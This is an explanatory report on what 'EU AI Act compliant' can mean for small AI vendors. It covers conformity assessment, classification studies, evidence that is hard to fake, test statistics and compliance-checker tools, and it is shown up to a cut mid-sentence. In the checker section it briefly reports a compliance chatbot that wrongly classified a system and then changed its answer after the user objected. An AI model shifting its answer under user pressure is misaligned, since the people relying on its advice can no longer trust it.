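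Annex IV requires the technical documentation to cover the system's intended purpose, development process, performance, limits and risk management, and the plan for monitoring it after sale. The documentation must also explain how the provider used any pre-trained model from a third party, and include test reports signed and dated by the responsible people.

Article 15 requires a CV tool to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act sets no minimum. The vendor has to declare its accuracy figures in the instructions. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds that the Act also leaves part of the risk assessment to the provider or deployer, and that neither the Commission's original impact assessment nor its later guidelines contain a specific method for calculating risk. Two competent vendors could therefore set different limits for similar tools and both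 argue that they comply. Unlike a vendor that cites the OECD principles, though, each would have to document its choice and defend it if an authority asked.

Article 17 also requires a quality management system, a set of written compliance procedures that cover design, testing, data, record-keeping, incident reports and contact with authorities, and assign responsibilities to named roles. In a company of eight people, one person may hold most of those roles.

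Customers receive the instructions for use, which include the system's declared accuracy. They have no general right under the Act to read the technical documentation, which the provider keeps for authorities. A customer who wants to read it needs a contract clause granting access or a provider willing to share it.

### Relief for small firms

Small firms get simpler paperwork but must meet the same technical requirements. The original Act let small and medium-sized enterprises, roughly those with fewer than 250 employees, supply the Annex IV information in a simplified way. The Commission must create a form for this, which firms choosing this option must use and notified bodies must accept. The Omnibus extended the option to small mid-caps, the next size up.

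The quality management system must be proportionate to the provider's size. Before the Omnibus, only microenterprises could meet some of its elements in a simplified way. Now all small and medium-sized firms can, if they have no partner or linked companies. The clinic vendor is a microenterprise and would have qualified under the old rule, so the change helps a firm of 40 people more. Even a firm of eight may not qualify if it belongs to a large group.

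The Act has always limited how far simplification can go, and the Omnibus kept that limit. Providers of any size must keep the "degree of rigour" that compliance requires. A small CV vendor may describe its bias tests more briefly than a large competitor, but it still has to run them.

### The three checks in Annex VI

For most systems on the Annex III list, the conformity assessment itself is short. It follows the internal control procedure, which the Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI* reproduces in full. The provider makes three checks:

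1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15.
3. It verifies that the design and development process, and the monitoring after sale, are consistent with that documentation.

The provider carries out all three checks itself, and two of them rely on a file that it wrote. Annex VI does not require a second checker, a minimum number of test cases or a report to anyone. If the CV vendor tested its tool only on well-formatted CVs from graduates, the employee who chose those CVs could also examine the file and find it satisfactory. The procedure can catch missing documents and inconsistencies, but it is much less likely to catch an honest mistake about what needed testing.

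Nothing becomes public at this stage. A buyer could ask who carried out the three checks, on what date, and on which version. A vendor that has done them should be able to answer quickly.

A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Because only unforeseen changes count, if the CV vendor expects its supplier to update the model twice a year, it can describe those updates and the retests in its original file. Nannini and colleagues argue that high-risk AI agents, which carry out chains of actions with little human involvement, can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how their behaviour changes.

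### Declaration, CE mark and registration

After the checks, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. Article 47 and Annex V require the declaration to identify the system and the provider, state that the system meets the Act, list any harmonised standards the provider relied on, and carry a date, a name and a signature. The declaration resembles the ISO/IEC format, but drawing it up makes the provider legally responsible for compliance. The provider must keep the declaration for ten years and give authorities a copy on request.

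The provider then adds the CE mark, which shows that the product meets the EU laws that require the mark. If the product is purely digital, the mark is digital too, and users must be able to access it easily. If a notified body took part in the conformity assessment, its identification number follows the mark. A CE mark without a number therefore usually means that the provider did the assessment itself.

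Finally, the provider registers itself and the system in the EU database before the sale. For the CV tool, the public entry will include its intended purpose, a short description of how it works, the instructions for use and a copy of the declaration. Outsiders learn more from this entry than from any other step in the procedure. It won't contain the test reports, so a reader can confirm that the vendor made a formal claim but not that the claim is right.

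The database also has gaps. Entries for law enforcement and migration go into a section closed to the public, and those for critical infrastructure go into national registers. Systems that are high-risk because of product law do not need an entry.

### When a notified body must take part

Biometric systems are the only group on the Annex III list that may need an outside assessor. They include remote identification, emotion recognition and sorting people by sensitive traits. Under Article 43, their provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications the Commission has adopted in their place. Otherwise, including when neither exists, it must go to a notified body.

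For the other seven areas, providers use internal control even if no agreed technical standard exists. Without one, the CV vendor would still assess itself, but the vendor of an emotion recognition tool would need a notified body.

Products covered by other EU safety laws follow the assessment procedure in those laws, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. The Omnibus explains that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself force a manufacturer to use a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. A manufacturer may keep that option if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI requirements. The Omnibus moved machinery out of this group, and most of the AI Act no longer applies to it directly. The EU will add matching requirements to the machinery rules instead.

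### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The AI Act keeps the New Approach, in which harmonised European standards supply the technical detail and a provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities can still prove that the system falls short. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so following a cybersecurity standard would not help the CV vendor if its rankings were biased.

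CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing these standards at the Commission's request. Nannini and colleagues list seven main drafts:

- quality management;
- risk management;
- logging, transparency and human oversight;
- accuracy and robustness;
- cybersecurity;
- data quality;
- bias.

In January 2026 only the draft on quality management had completed its public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. The other six were still working drafts. CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish by the end of 2026 and planned to publish the six most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote. In July 2026 EU lawmakers still gave late standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

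A harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only after CEN and CENELEC have published it and the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. A vendor that says it "follows the harmonised standards" should be able to provide the Official Journal reference. Until it can, it has to argue from the text of Articles 9 to 15, which is slower and less certain.

### The clinic assistant under two intended purposes

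The duties that apply to a piece of software can differ greatly depending on what the vendor sells it for. For example, a vendor could sell the same assistant to answer staff questions about office procedures and draft appointment letters, or to recommend a dose for a particular patient.

| | Office assistant | Dosing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Likely category | Transparency duties only | High-risk, through medical device law |
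| Main duties | Tell staff that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and mark generated text in a machine-readable way | The same, plus Articles 9 to 15, quality management, a declaration and a CE mark |
| Who assesses it | Nobody has to | A notified body |
| When the AI Act's main duties start | August 2026 | August 2028 |
| What a clinic can see | The AI notice | The CE mark with the notified body's number, and the instructions for use |

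The dosing assistant is high-risk because EU medical device law generally requires a notified body to assess software that informs treatment decisions. Its vendor therefore cannot use internal control. The medical device rules already apply, so a vendor that sells a dosing tool without that assessment has a legal problem now, despite the AI Act's delay to 2028.

The assistant's actual use lies between these versions. It answers staff questions from the clinic's own protocols, including questions about dosage. If it only finds and displays the right passage, the vendor can argue that it is a search tool. If it combines the passage with a patient's weight and kidney function to calculate a dose, that argument is very hard to defend. The wording on the vendor's web page also matters, because "finds your dosing protocol" and "helps doctors choose the right dose" describe different intended purposes.

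Patients gain little from the duties that apply to the office assistant. The notice is for people who interact directly with the AI, which here means the staff. A patient who receives a letter drafted by the assistant does not interact with it, so on a plain reading Article 50 does not require anyone to tell the patient about the AI.

Emergency triage software would be harder to classify, because Annex III lists emergency triage and the software may also be a medical device. If both apply, the Omnibus requires the vendor to follow the procedure in medical device law.

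### How reliably practitioners classify systems

Vendors find this first step difficult. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) built a web tool that leads users through the Act's categories and tested it with 78 employees of one company with more than 100,000 staff. They watched 11 employees classify real AI projects and let the other 67 work alone.

Twenty-one of the 67 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question of whether another EU law covers the product and requires a third-party assessment, the question that decides the dosing assistant's category. In the observed sessions, people also struggled with the term "safety component" and the definition of an AI system. Some considered how people might misuse their product instead of what it was for, and often chose the wrong category as a result. Only half of those who answered a follow-up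 survey felt confident classifying a system with the tool alone.

The study measured obstacles and confidence, but not how often participants reached the right answer. They had advantages that a small vendor lacks, including a tool whose legal logic two experts had checked. An eight-person company would probably find the task harder, although it may have only one product to classify.

Researchers also have trouble classifying products from the outside. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* examined public descriptions of 628 German AI startups, using a language model followed by expert legal review. It could not classify 69 of them, about 11%, because details were missing or the category depended on how customers used the product. It classified 25.4% of the other 559 as high-risk, 26.3% as having transparency duties and 48.3% as low-risk. Among 111 generative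 AI startups, which are probably closer to wrapper companies, 12% were high-risk and 59% had transparency duties.

The appliedAI Institute contrasts its figure of 25.4% high-risk startups with the Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The comparison is loose, because the institute classified each startup by its riskiest use, while the Commission estimated a share of all applications. The number of unclassified startups is more useful here, because even specialists could not tell from public material which rules would apply to roughly one startup in nine.

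That is still better than the earlier result in appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), which used drafts of the law and found the risk class of 40% of systems unclear. The two studies' methods and samples differ, so the final wording of the Act may explain only part of the improvement.

Low-risk products can be hard to sort too. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), an automated classifier did well on prohibited and high-risk descriptions but had trouble separating limited from minimal risk. Careful readers of the Act also disagree about its requirements. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 requirements from Articles 9 to 15 into three types. Their agreement was 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. They agreed most about duties to produce documents and least about which requirements concern risks specific to AI.

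None of these studies shows how often vendors choose the wrong category under the final Act. Confusion would lead some vendors to choose too high a category and others too low, but only choosing too low saves a vendor money. Buyers therefore have more reason to check a claim of low risk than a claim of high risk.

### What "EU AI Act compliant" can mean in December 2026

The phrase currently covers very different amounts of work.

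| Product | What a truthful claim covers today | What a buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, such as the CV tool | No banned practice, some support for staff's understanding of AI, and any transparency duties | Whether the vendor has begun a risk assessment and a technical file, which the Act does not yet require |
| Transparency-only, such as the office assistant | The same basic duties, plus telling users about the AI and marking its output | The notice on the screen and the marking in a sample of text |
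| Minimal-risk, such as a spam filter | No banned practice and some support for staff's understanding of AI | What the product does, and what training the staff received |

The claim is least informative for the product that could do the most harm, because the CV vendor isn't yet required to test its tool for bias. The vendor of the office assistant must already meet its main duties, and a clinic can check some of them in a few minutes.

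The gap won't close completely in December 2027, because high-risk systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their designs change significantly afterwards. Lawmakers explain in the Omnibus that if a provider has lawfully sold even one unit by then, it may keep selling the same type and model without additional certification. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

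Wrapper companies change their products often, so many may lose this protection quickly. But the Omnibus does not specify whether a new version of the upstream model counts as a significant change in design, and vendors have an incentive to argue that it doesn't. If the CV vendor signs its first customer in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, it could truthfully advertise the tool to private recruiters as compliant in 2029 without ever carrying out the checks in Annex VI.

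## Evidence that could confirm or refute a claim

The AI Act won't always require a vendor to check its product before selling it, so buyers often have to ask for evidence themselves and judge how easily the vendor could have made it up. A vendor can write "compliant" on a web page in a minute, but inventing six months of consistent server logs would take much longer, and the vendor can't invent the result of a test that the customer runs.

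### Seven kinds of evidence, from easiest to hardest to fake

| Evidence | Who can usually obtain it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, such as web copy or a declaration | Anyone, for web copy; authorities, for a declaration | Whether anybody checked the product |
| Policy, such as a rule that staff retest after every update | Customers who ask | Whether staff follow it |
| Technical documentation | Authorities, and customers whose contract allows it | Whether the description fits the version now running |
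| Test results | Customers who ask, and authorities | How the product handles questions that the vendor left out |
| Raw logs | The vendor, authorities, and customers with access to their own records | Whether an answer was right |
| A test repeated by an outsider | Anyone with an account and suitable questions | Why the product failed, or how it will behave after the next update |
| Monitoring after release | The vendor for all its customers, and each customer for its own use | Harm that nobody noticed or reported |

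This order reflects how hard each kind of evidence is to fake, not how useful it is. A declaration takes little more effort to write than a slogan, although a false declaration can have legal consequences. A vendor can adapt a policy from a template in an afternoon. Technical documentation takes real work, but the vendor writes all of it.

Selective reporting is probably more common than forgery. A vendor can run five tests and report only the best result without inventing anything. A buyer should therefore ask for the test questions, the answers, the grading rules and any unreported runs.

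Logs are harder to fake because customers can check them against what they already know. If a nurse asked the clinic assistant about paracetamol at 14:10 on Tuesday, the log should contain the question, the passages the software retrieved and the answer. The vendor could still edit the log later, unless each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that any change leaves a mismatch. Monitoring results are even harder to fake because many customers see the errors over many months. But the vendor usually compiles the figures and may count only the complaints it accepts.

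### From a legal requirement to a test

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set goals for high-risk systems but don't specify how to test whether they are met. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) sorts the Act's duties into 11 requirements, splits these into 48 narrower ones and proposes 66 ways to verify them, drawn from technical standards, an auditors' manual and research papers. Each method is either a control, which examines a company's processes and safeguards, or a test, which measures how the system behaves.

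For accuracy, the steps are:

1. Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
2. Buscemi and colleagues place this article under "technical robustness and safety", which has four parts. One of them is accuracy and uncertainty.
3. For that part they list a single activity, model calibration, in which the assessor reviews whether the system's confidence scores match its performance.

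A well-calibrated system is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Suppose the CV tool gives each applicant a probability of meeting a job's minimum requirements. Its vendor could select the applicants who scored about 80% and have experienced recruiters check how many meet the requirements.

A well-calibrated tool can still be inaccurate. If it always reports 50% confidence and is right half the time, it is perfectly calibrated but not much use. Buscemi and colleagues cover ordinary performance figures later, under technical documentation, where the assessor looks for validation evidence, but they don't set a pass mark for either calibration or performance.

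Wrapper companies may also struggle to run the calibration test, because it needs the model's probabilities. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) notes that access to these probabilities varies among API models, and that some providers return them only for the most likely next words. Word probabilities also don't give the probability that a dose is correct.

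Article 14 requires human oversight, which leads to a different kind of evidence. Buscemi and colleagues divide oversight into three parts with seven activities, all of them controls. One is to confirm that a person can take over from the system at any time during operation. An assessor of the CV tool could confirm that recruiters have a button for reversing a ranking without learning whether they ever press it. A more demanding vendor could slip 20 badly ranked applications into a batch of 200 and count how many the recruiters correct.

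Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests. A vendor could complete the other 53, and claim to have done about 80% of the checks, without measuring how its product behaves. Buscemi and colleagues don't present the list as exhaustive, and controls also matter, since nobody can investigate a failure without logs.

Their worked example has the same weakness. It covers a system the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks inside vehicles. The manual override entry lists engineers' ability to overrule the system "during development", although the activity concerns operation. The calibration entry lists confidence intervals, which express uncertainty about a measured result but don't establish whether the system's own confidence is justified. Other entries describe plans, such as a notice in future vehicles. The example is useful for organising evidence, but it contains no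 test scores that an outsider could check.

### An emotion recogniser that passed its own assessment

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) took one system through a self-assessment and published the scores. The system is part of RIOT, an art installation showing a film that changes with the viewer's emotions. The software uses a webcam image of the viewer's face to classify the emotion as anger, fear, calm or surprise.

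In an earlier attempt, the researchers found faults they could not fix because nobody maintained the original software any longer. This time they rebuilt the old model as a baseline, improved it and assessed the result using a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue works like a long questionnaire and covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

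| | Baseline | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Adjustable parameters | About 1,700 | More than 300,000 |
| Original images | 20,940 | 23,630 |

The baseline's accuracy looked mediocre but usable, since random guessing among four emotions would be right 25% of the time. Testing then showed that the model's confidence was only about 27%, even when its answer was correct. Its entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, was 1.38. Entropy is calculated as −Σ p ln p, summed over the four emotions, and ranges from 0, when the model puts all its probability on one emotion, to ln 4, or about 1.386, when it gives each emotion 25%. The baseline's entropy was almost the maximum, so its probabilities barely distinguished one emotion from another.

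Autischer and colleagues conclude that the baseline was not dependable. Its low confidence may have a partly technical cause. They trained the baseline with a method that rewards the relative sizes of its four output scores and ignores their overall scale. If they then converted the scores into probabilities with the usual softmax formula, even a score of 1 for the right emotion and 0 for the rest would become only about 48% confidence. The model may therefore have been better at recognising emotions than its confidence implied. But nobody could have used that confidence to decide when to trust the model, and the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed the problem.

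For the improved model, the researchers used a larger network, a different training method and an extra collection of images. They also altered images to imitate poor lighting, blur and head coverings. The difference in accuracy isn't an exact measure of the improvement, because they tested the two models on different sets of images.

If 78.7% is the improved model's average confidence over all the test images, the model is about ten percentage points more confident than it is accurate. Autischer and colleagues count the rise in confidence as a gain in reliability, but it might count as a new fault under the calibration check that Buscemi and colleagues describe.

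### Who decides what counts as a pass

The improved model passed on reliability because its accuracy exceeded a 60% minimum. It passed on fairness although it did worse for some groups:

- It was right for 69.78% of female faces and 66.22% of male faces.
- It was right for nearly 70% of Caucasian faces, 67% of Asian faces and 62% of African-American faces. The largest gap between racial groups was 7.85 percentage points.
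- It was right for more than 68% of people under 70, but for only 45.61% of people aged 70 and over.

Autischer and colleagues judged the racial gap acceptable without stating a limit. They left the oldest group's result as it was because they could not find more training images and because older people were not the installation's main audience. They add that the problem would have to be solved before certification for other uses.

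That may be reasonable for an art installation, but the model would have failed if the 60% minimum had applied to each age group separately. It would also have failed on heavily blurred images, at 54.89%, a result the researchers accepted because an operator can control blur. The group figures also depend on separate software that the researchers used to label people's race, gender and age.

Autischer and colleagues assessed only reliability and fairness. They ran out of time to assess other dimensions that also carried medium risk. A vendor could shorten this to "passed the Fraunhofer assessment", and a care home reading that would not learn that the product does badly on most of the home's residents or that nobody examined data protection. Autischer and colleagues state that their result doesn't establish compliance with the AI Act, which would currently require a notified body for a system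 like this one.

A vendor has to set some pass marks itself, since the law provides so few. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), advises firms to set them before testing so that nobody can move them after seeing the results, though a firm can adjust a mark later if it gives a proper reason. IMDA suggests comparing the product with human performance, similar products or its own previous version, and recommends absolute limits for the most serious failures. For example, Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, uses 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% safe responses, but a single piece of harmful specialist advice calls for an investigation whatever the overall score.

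Paul and Nandy propose a formula for the pass mark in robustness tests, such as attempts to trick a chatbot into giving forbidden advice. The pass mark is the higher of a minimum for the field and the vendor's documented level minus a stated tolerance. If the clinic vendor has documented that its assistant resists 97% of such attempts, allows a drop of one percentage point and accepts a minimum of 95%, the pass mark is 96%. The vendor still chooses the numbers, but it must write down a source for each, and a clinic can dispute them.

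Raza and colleagues also recommend reporting every score with a range of uncertainty and the settings that produced it, and marking anything unmeasured as "N/A". A summary of the emotion recogniser would then show two results and four entries marked "N/A".

### What Singapore's pilot learned

Singapore has tried outside testing on products that organisations already use. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, brought together 17 organisations with generative AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms, according to its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). Testers had to examine the finished application as well as the model inside it. Twelve of the applications were for internal users, and most kept a person involved in the work.

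The main difficulty was finding or generating relevant test data, which was a problem in 13 of the 17 projects. Testers rarely used ready-made question sets, except to look for harmful content, because such sets could not show whether an application answered correctly from a company's own documents. Five projects had problems with confidentiality, privacy or security, and three had trouble reproducing results.

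Changi General Hospital's project is the closest to the clinic assistant. Its application summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up for individual patients. The tester, Softserve, first compared the final output with a medical expert's answer. It later also compared the facts the model extracted with the correct facts, then applied the medical guideline's decision rules to those facts and checked the resulting recommendation. Softserve could then trace a wrong recommendation to a misread report or a misapplied guideline.

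An AI output can score well on general quality metrics despite a serious error. AI Verify Foundation gives the example of a colonoscopy summary that omits the number of polyps, which may make the summary useless even if it scores well for completeness on a standard metric.

Another participant, MIND Interview, sells software that screens job candidates, much like the CV tool. Its tester, Fairly, calculated impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool shortlisted 30% of male applicants and 24% of female applicants, the ratio for women would be 0.8. A customer with enough applicants could calculate these ratios from its own records.

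Most testers used another language model to grade at least some answers because people could not read them all, but they still needed experts to check the grading. Leigh Bates of PwC, one of the testing firms, warns in the report that a grading model from the same family as the application's model may be biased, although PwC had not seen this in its own work. A wrapper company can easily run into this problem if it uses one supplier for both models.

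Many projects took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and most testers used a few hundred test cases. For the clinic vendor, that much work would occupy one of its eight employees full-time for roughly one to two and a half weeks. This seems manageable once, but harder if the vendor has to repeat all the testing after every update.

The organisers deliberately did not ask for the test results, so the pilot is good evidence about how to test an application but not about how often such applications fail. A buyer also could not assume that another tester would have reached the same verdict. In AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*, participants ask for standards that would lead two testers of the same system to the same result, and for accreditation of testing firms. The work has continued since July 2025 in a longer programme, which OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) lists as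 ongoing.

### Upstream documents and silent updates

Even a good test of the clinic assistant reveals little about how the model inside it was made. For that, the vendor relies on what the model company discloses under Article 53 of the AI Act. The company must publish a summary of the training content, and it must generally also tell firms that build on its model about the model's capabilities and limitations.

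The vendor can learn about known weaknesses from these documents, but neither the documents nor good scores on public tests can show that the assistant reads a clinic's dosage table correctly. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* warns that a model with strong scores may still fail once a firm adds its own data, filters and document retrieval.

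A model company's summary can also be in order when the downstream firm's records are not. Paul and Nandy examined a chatbot that gave regulated advice and found the model company's summary in place. But the chatbot's owner had trained the model further on 42,000 examples, a third of them from a contractor with no documented quality process.

Updates are another problem, because a test result applies only to the version tested. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *LAAF* that model companies change weights, safety filters and standing instructions after release. The companies' customers also change prompts and documents, so the system may have changed within a week of a regulator's inspection.

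Paul and Nandy examined a chatbot in which three rebuilds of the document index over six weeks raised the share of answers with made-up content from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. With that many questions, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The owner had also edited the prompt template three times without a compliance review.

Version pinning deals with part of the problem. The vendor's software requests a specific dated version of the model rather than the latest one. The vendor can also pin the model that searches the documents and store a hash of the document collection, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file. A pinned version is available only until the model company retires it, and the company may change a safety filter around the model even if the weights stay the same.

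When the vendor changes something, it needs a regression test, which runs the same questions on the old and new versions and compares the answers. IMDA advises that a new version should be at least as safe as the previous one. The vendor should check individual answers as well as the total score, because an update could correct ten letters and break two dosage answers. It should also keep some questions out of everyday development, because its staff may otherwise gradually tune the prompts to the test.

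Logs make it possible to investigate problems that the tests missed. For each answer, the clinic vendor should record the model version, prompt version, retrieved passages and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. The advisory chatbot ran at a temperature of 0.7, but its owner did not log this for each request. Two customers could have asked the same question and received contradictory advice, and the owner would have had no record to help explain why. The clinic's logs would contain patient data, so the vendor would have to restrict access to them and delete them on schedule.

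### How many clean tests support "under 1%"

Suppose the clinic vendor wants to advertise that its assistant gets fewer than 1% of dosage questions wrong. Testing it on 100 questions and finding no errors wouldn't prove the claim, because an assistant with a true error rate of 2% would still answer all 100 correctly about 13% of the time.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

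(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small failure rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | Approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The vendor therefore needs about 300 tests without an error. If one answer is wrong, it needs about 475 tests in total, with no second error, to support the same claim. It can't remove the failed question or keep trying new sets of questions until one produces no errors. Even with an honest procedure, about one in twenty assistants with a true failure rate of 1% would answer 300 questions without an error.

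The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and representative. Thirty questions, each worded in ten ways, provide much less evidence than 300 separate questions. The questions should also resemble those that nurses and doctors ask, including the badly typed ones. If only 15 of the 300 concern children, the failure rate for children's doses could still be as high as about 18% even if all 15 answers pass. And if the grader overlooks mistakes, the bound applies only to the mistakes the grader can recognise.

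IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Those numbers are sensible for finding common faults, but even 200 answers without a failure can't support a claim that the failure rate is under 1%. IMDA also repeats the pilot report's figure that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts. The correct number is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing even one failure is only about 63%.

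The same arithmetic applies to monitoring. The owner of the advisory chatbot reviewed 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, or 0.4%. Paul and Nandy consider that share far too small, but the number of answers reviewed matters more than the share. If the owner chose the 50 answers at random and found no failures, the chatbot could still have a failure rate as high as about 6%. Six days of such reviews would provide 300 answers, as long as the system did not change during that time. After a model update, the count starts again at zero.

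### The least evidence for each part of the clinic vendor's claim

The clinic vendor's claim to follow the OECD principles, the EU AI Act and WHO guidance needs different evidence for each part. For the OECD principles and WHO guidance, evidence can show only whether the assistant meets the vendor's own written version of them.

| Part of the claim | Least evidence that would settle it | What would refute it |
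|---|---|---|
| Aligned with "the OECD" | None, until the vendor names a text | Nothing |
| Follows the five OECD principles | A written tenet and pass mark for each principle, test results for the current version that a clinic has repeated on a sample, and a named person who answers for errors | A failed pass mark, or a principle with no tenet |
| The vendor is the provider | The name on the product, and a contract that states who developed it | Another company's name on the product |
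| The assistant is not high-risk | The written intended purpose, the sales material and a trial session that all fit that category | Sales material that offers to choose a patient's dose |
| Meets the AI Act's current duties, as an office assistant | The AI notice on the screen, machine-readable marking in sample letters, and a record of support for staff's understanding of AI | A missing notice or missing marking |
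| Meets the AI Act's high-risk duties, as a dosing assistant | A notified body's certificate that covers those duties and the version in use | No certificate, or one for a different product or version |
| Follows WHO's six principles | The title of the document, then the same evidence as for the OECD principles | A failed pass mark, or a principle with no tenet |
| Follows WHO's recommendations to governments | Proof of one named measure, such as a published impact assessment with an outside auditor's report | No published assessment or no outside audit |
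| WHO or the OECD has approved the assistant | Written authorisation that the organisation itself confirms | A denial from the organisation |

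## Compliance software and purchased certificates

Collecting that evidence takes staff time, and a company of eight may prefer to buy a product that promises to do the work. Some products work out which rules apply. Others record what an AI system does while it runs. Outside firms also sell certificates and audit reports. Two common examples are certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work, and SOC 2 reports, which are American audit reports on how a company protects its customers' data.

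| Purchase | What goes in | What comes out | What the output proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance checker | The vendor's answers about its product | A risk category and a list of duties | That somebody gave those answers |
| Evidence-collection software | Records from the running system, and settings that the vendor chooses | Logs and test results, sorted by article of the AI Act | That the system produced those records, if nobody could edit them afterwards |
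| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Policies, records and interviews with staff | A certificate for the company's management of AI | That an auditor found the required procedures at work in a sample |
| SOC 2 report | Evidence of security measures | An accountant's opinion | That the accountant judged those measures suitable, and sometimes that they worked over a period |

### What automated checkers cover

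In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) searched for checkers as a software developer might, using Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and OpenAI's store of custom chatbots. They found 45, inspected them in September 2025, and studied 12 that were public, popular and up to date with the final text of the Act. The European Commission runs one of the 12, and another drew an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

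Eight of the 12 tools are questionnaires. In six of them, the next question depends on the last answer, while the other two have the same questions for everyone. Two more tools are chatbots, and the remaining two analyse technical material, such as a model's test scores or its documentation.

Ten of the 12 tools covered the Act's banned practices and its definition of high-risk systems. But only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which set the technical requirements for high-risk systems, and none of the six branching questionnaires covered any of these articles. The CV vendor would learn from most of these tools that its product is high-risk, but would learn much less about how to test it for bias. Tao and colleagues point out that a few questions are enough to suggest a category, while assessing data governance or cybersecurity requires evidence from inside the company. A tool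 that promises only to classify a product has then done what it promised, but its user may think no compliance work remains.

Tao and colleagues put six invented cases, including a CV screener and a spam filter, through the eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports. One tool's reports averaged 46 words and another's 1,023. Only four of the eight tools reported whether the user was a provider, a deployer or something else, although many of the duties depend on that role.

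Tao and colleagues used a list of 213 cues for uncertain or conditional language to detect hedging, and found it in an average of 65% of the sentences in a report. This measure is crude, since "may" is sometimes the right word in legal guidance. The more serious problem is that the reports often failed to identify the missing fact that would settle the question. One report for the supplier of a general-purpose model stated that "obligations on high risk AI systems may apply directly or indirectly", without explaining how to find out. The reports also contained 220 sentences with words such as "must", "should" or "need", but 168 of these were not instructions, and most of those named a duty without describing how to carry it out.

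The tools also depend heavily on the user's answers, and Tao and colleagues saw no sign that any of the 12 checked those answers for mistakes or contradictions. One questionnaire treated all "real-time biometric identification" as prohibited, although the Act's ban concerns police use in public places, so a vendor with a lawful biometric product had to give a false answer to continue. A tool can just as easily understate a product's risk. If the clinic vendor describes its assistant as a search tool, a checker will classify it as one, even if doctors use it to calculate doses.

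The chatbots were less consistent. One classified a case as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, but correctly classified the same case as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot wrongly called a system prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk after the user objected. A vendor could also object to a correct "high-risk" answer and keep only the last page of the conversation.

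Two tools give a compliance score whose basis is not always clear. A score may only summarise the vendor's own answers, so "92% compliant" could mean that the vendor ticked 92% of the boxes. A third tool bases its score on tests of a model. That is better evidence, but if the vendor's product is built on another company's model, the score would describe that model and not the finished product.

Tao and colleagues did not establish a definitive legal answer for every case, so they could not measure how often the checkers are wrong. They advise firms to use the tools for initial orientation, not as evidence of compliance. Reports from before July 2026 need particular care because they cannot reflect the Digital Omnibus and its later dates for high-risk systems.

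### One adviser, two scores

A vendor can also ask a chatbot for advice about its duties. In *TESSA*, Sillberg, Kemell and colleagues (2026) describe one they built for small firms by giving a custom version of ChatGPT its own instructions, guidance documents and a list of classified examples. They put 100 questions about the AI Act to TESSA and to ordinary ChatGPT, which ran on the same underlying model, and compared both sets of answers with expected answers they had written.

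In a first round of scoring, with help from a language model, 90% of TESSA's answers fully matched the expected ones. An experienced AI lawyer then reviewed the answers and put the figure at 71%. Ordinary ChatGPT fell from 83% to 70%, although one passage in *TESSA* gives its first score as 87%. The lawyer also rated the quality of the answers:

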